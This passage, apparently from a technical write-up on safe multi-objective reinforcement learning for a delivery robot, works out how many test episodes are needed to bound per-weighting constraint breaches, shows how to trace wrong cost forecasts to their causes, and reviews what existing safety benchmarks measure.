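The designer needs the larger number of episodes when planning to keep the weightings that pass and withdraw the others. If a single breach at any weighting fails the whole agent, 300 episodes per weighting are enough, because an agent with even one bad weighting has at most a 5 percent chance of passing.

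These numbers assume no breaches. A designer who wants to allow one breach for a single weighting must decide this before the test, and needs 473 episodes to support the same 1 percent bound. Running more episodes after a breach until the result looks acceptable invalidates the calculation.

If exposure has a standard deviation of 2 units between episodes, the average over 300 episodes has a margin of error of about 0.19, so the measured average must be below 3.81 to show with 95 percent confidence that the true average is below 4. For the policy with 40 units in one run out of ten, the standard deviation is 12 and the margin is 1.14, so the measured average must be below 2.86.

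This calculation can also miss a rarer disaster. An accident that adds 1,000 units of exposure in one episode out of 1,000 raises the expected exposure by one unit, but there is a 74 percent chance that it won't occur in any of 300 episodes.

Testing twenty weightings for 600 episodes each takes 12,000 episodes. At an hour per episode, a robot would have to run continuously for 500 days, so most of this testing has to happen in a simulator. Under set-max selection, the designer can test the winning policies instead of the weightings. Two winning policies need about 370 episodes each, which together take about a month of continuous running.

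The episodes must also be independent and resemble normal use. Three hundred runs on one quiet morning provide little evidence of how the agent behaves on a busy afternoon. The result applies only to the agent tested, not to others trained by the same method. Tomilin and colleagues measured how much final results vary between training runs with different random seeds. The 95 percent confidence interval extended about 90 percent of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. On two tasks, three seeds happened to produce similar results and gave a narrower interval than 20 seeds did.

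### Tracing a failed test to its cause

Logs of the features at each step can show why a cost forecast was wrong. Let $C$ be the average realised cost, $\Phi$ the average feature totals that the agent actually collected, $\hat\psi$ the forecast and $\hat{\mathbf{w}}_c$ the cost weights in use. The error splits into two parts:

$$C - \hat\psi\cdot\hat{\mathbf{w}}_c = \big(C - \Phi\cdot\hat{\mathbf{w}}_c\big) + \big(\Phi - \hat\psi\big)\cdot\hat{\mathbf{w}}_c$$

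The first part is the cost that the features and weights do not explain. The second is the difference between the features the agent collected and those it predicted. Under GPI, $\hat\psi$ is the forecast for the stored policy that supplied the first action.

Suppose the robot predicts a cost of 4 but the actual cost is 6. If the recorded features also give 4, the designer should look for a problem with the features or the cost weights. If they give 6, the forecast is wrong for the behavior or the environment in the test. The designer should check for both problems even when the prediction matches the actual cost, because opposite errors can cancel out.

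| What the test shows | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with the same features have consistently different costs in different places | Missing feature | Add the feature and learn its forecast for every policy |
| The recorded features give the wrong cost, but refitted weights correct it | Poor fit | Refit the weights with the new steps included |
| Costs match the forecasts, but a policy trained for this weighting scores much higher | Uncovered weighting | Add that policy to the set |
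| Each stored policy matches its forecast alone, but their combination costs more | GPI overrun | Use set-max selection or a sufficient safety weight |
| The forecasts match old runs but not new ones | Changed dynamics | Learn the forecasts again under the new conditions |

If the forecasts don't match the old runs either, they were inaccurate from the start and need more training. A weighting can also lack coverage because no stored policy meets the limit there, for example, when the estimate of $\lambda$ never converges.

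A designer can test the agent under changed dynamics before they occur in use. The simulator in *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) applies repeatable disturbances to a robot's controls, measurements and inertia. For the delivery robot, the designer could halve the braking power and repeat the test at the same weightings.

### What existing benchmarks measure

Safety benchmarks usually define a cost separate from the reward and set a limit on it, but they don't include a range of user weightings. Tomilin and colleagues call *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) the most widely used benchmark for safe continuous control. Girstl and colleagues used its companion library of algorithms, OmniSafe, for their comparisons. In 2025, HASARD extended this kind of testing to agents that learn from images in a first-person shooter game, and SafeOR-Gym extended it to planning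 problems in operations research.

Tomilin and colleagues' 2026 benchmark has eight tasks with three levels of difficulty. It counts a policy as safe if its average cost over 128 episodes is below 25. Even if none of the 128 episodes exceeded the limit, we could conclude only that the breach rate is below about 2.3 percent. The researchers also ran one method with limits of 15, 25 and 35. It adapted to all three, and tightening the limit lowered reward much more than loosening it raised reward. These runs test different limits, as Yao and colleagues' experiments did, but don't change an agent's trade-off weights after training.

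Multi-objective tools, by contrast, lack safety limits. MO-Gymnasium, a standard library of multi-objective environments, returns a vector of rewards without a separate cost limit. PufferMO, the faster toolkit from de las Heras Molins and colleagues, can test whether an agent responds to its weights, but their experiments didn't include a limit either. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines several objectives with safety limits and aims for zero violations during learning. Its method fixes the user's preference before exploration, and according to the paper, a different preference may require more interaction with the environment.

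Bui and Huynh come closest to measuring breaches under re-weighting. They changed the preferences and the limit every 50 steps and reported the average cost and the violation rate. Their method had no violations on any of the eight tasks. But the other three methods also had none in 21 of 24 results, and their highest violation rate was 0.24 percent. One of those methods, GPI-LS, has no mechanism for keeping a cost within a limit. The limits were therefore probably too loose to separate safe methods from unsafe ones.

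This is partly because the cost equals one hundredth of the average squared action, so it can't exceed 0.01 when actions lie between −1 and 1. The limit was 0.01 in the tests with fixed preferences and varied from 0.005 to 0.020 in the tests with changing preferences.

Their violation rate is also an average over all the changing preferences, so it doesn't show which weighting caused a breach. For fixed preferences, they used versions of hypervolume and average utility that leave out any result over the limit, which can also hide a breach. At a safety weight of 0.7, the adjusted utility would leave out Fast and record Cautious's score of 4.3, even though the robot would follow Fast.

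None of these tools appears to report how often a trained agent exceeds its limit at each weighting a user may choose. A designer can measure this by adding adjustable weights to a safety benchmark and recording breaches separately for each weighting. At 1,000 steps per episode, the 12,000 episodes calculated above require 12 million steps. At the highest speeds that Tomilin and colleagues measured, their simulator would run these steps in about 12 seconds, and Safety-Gymnasium would take between ten minutes and a little over an hour.
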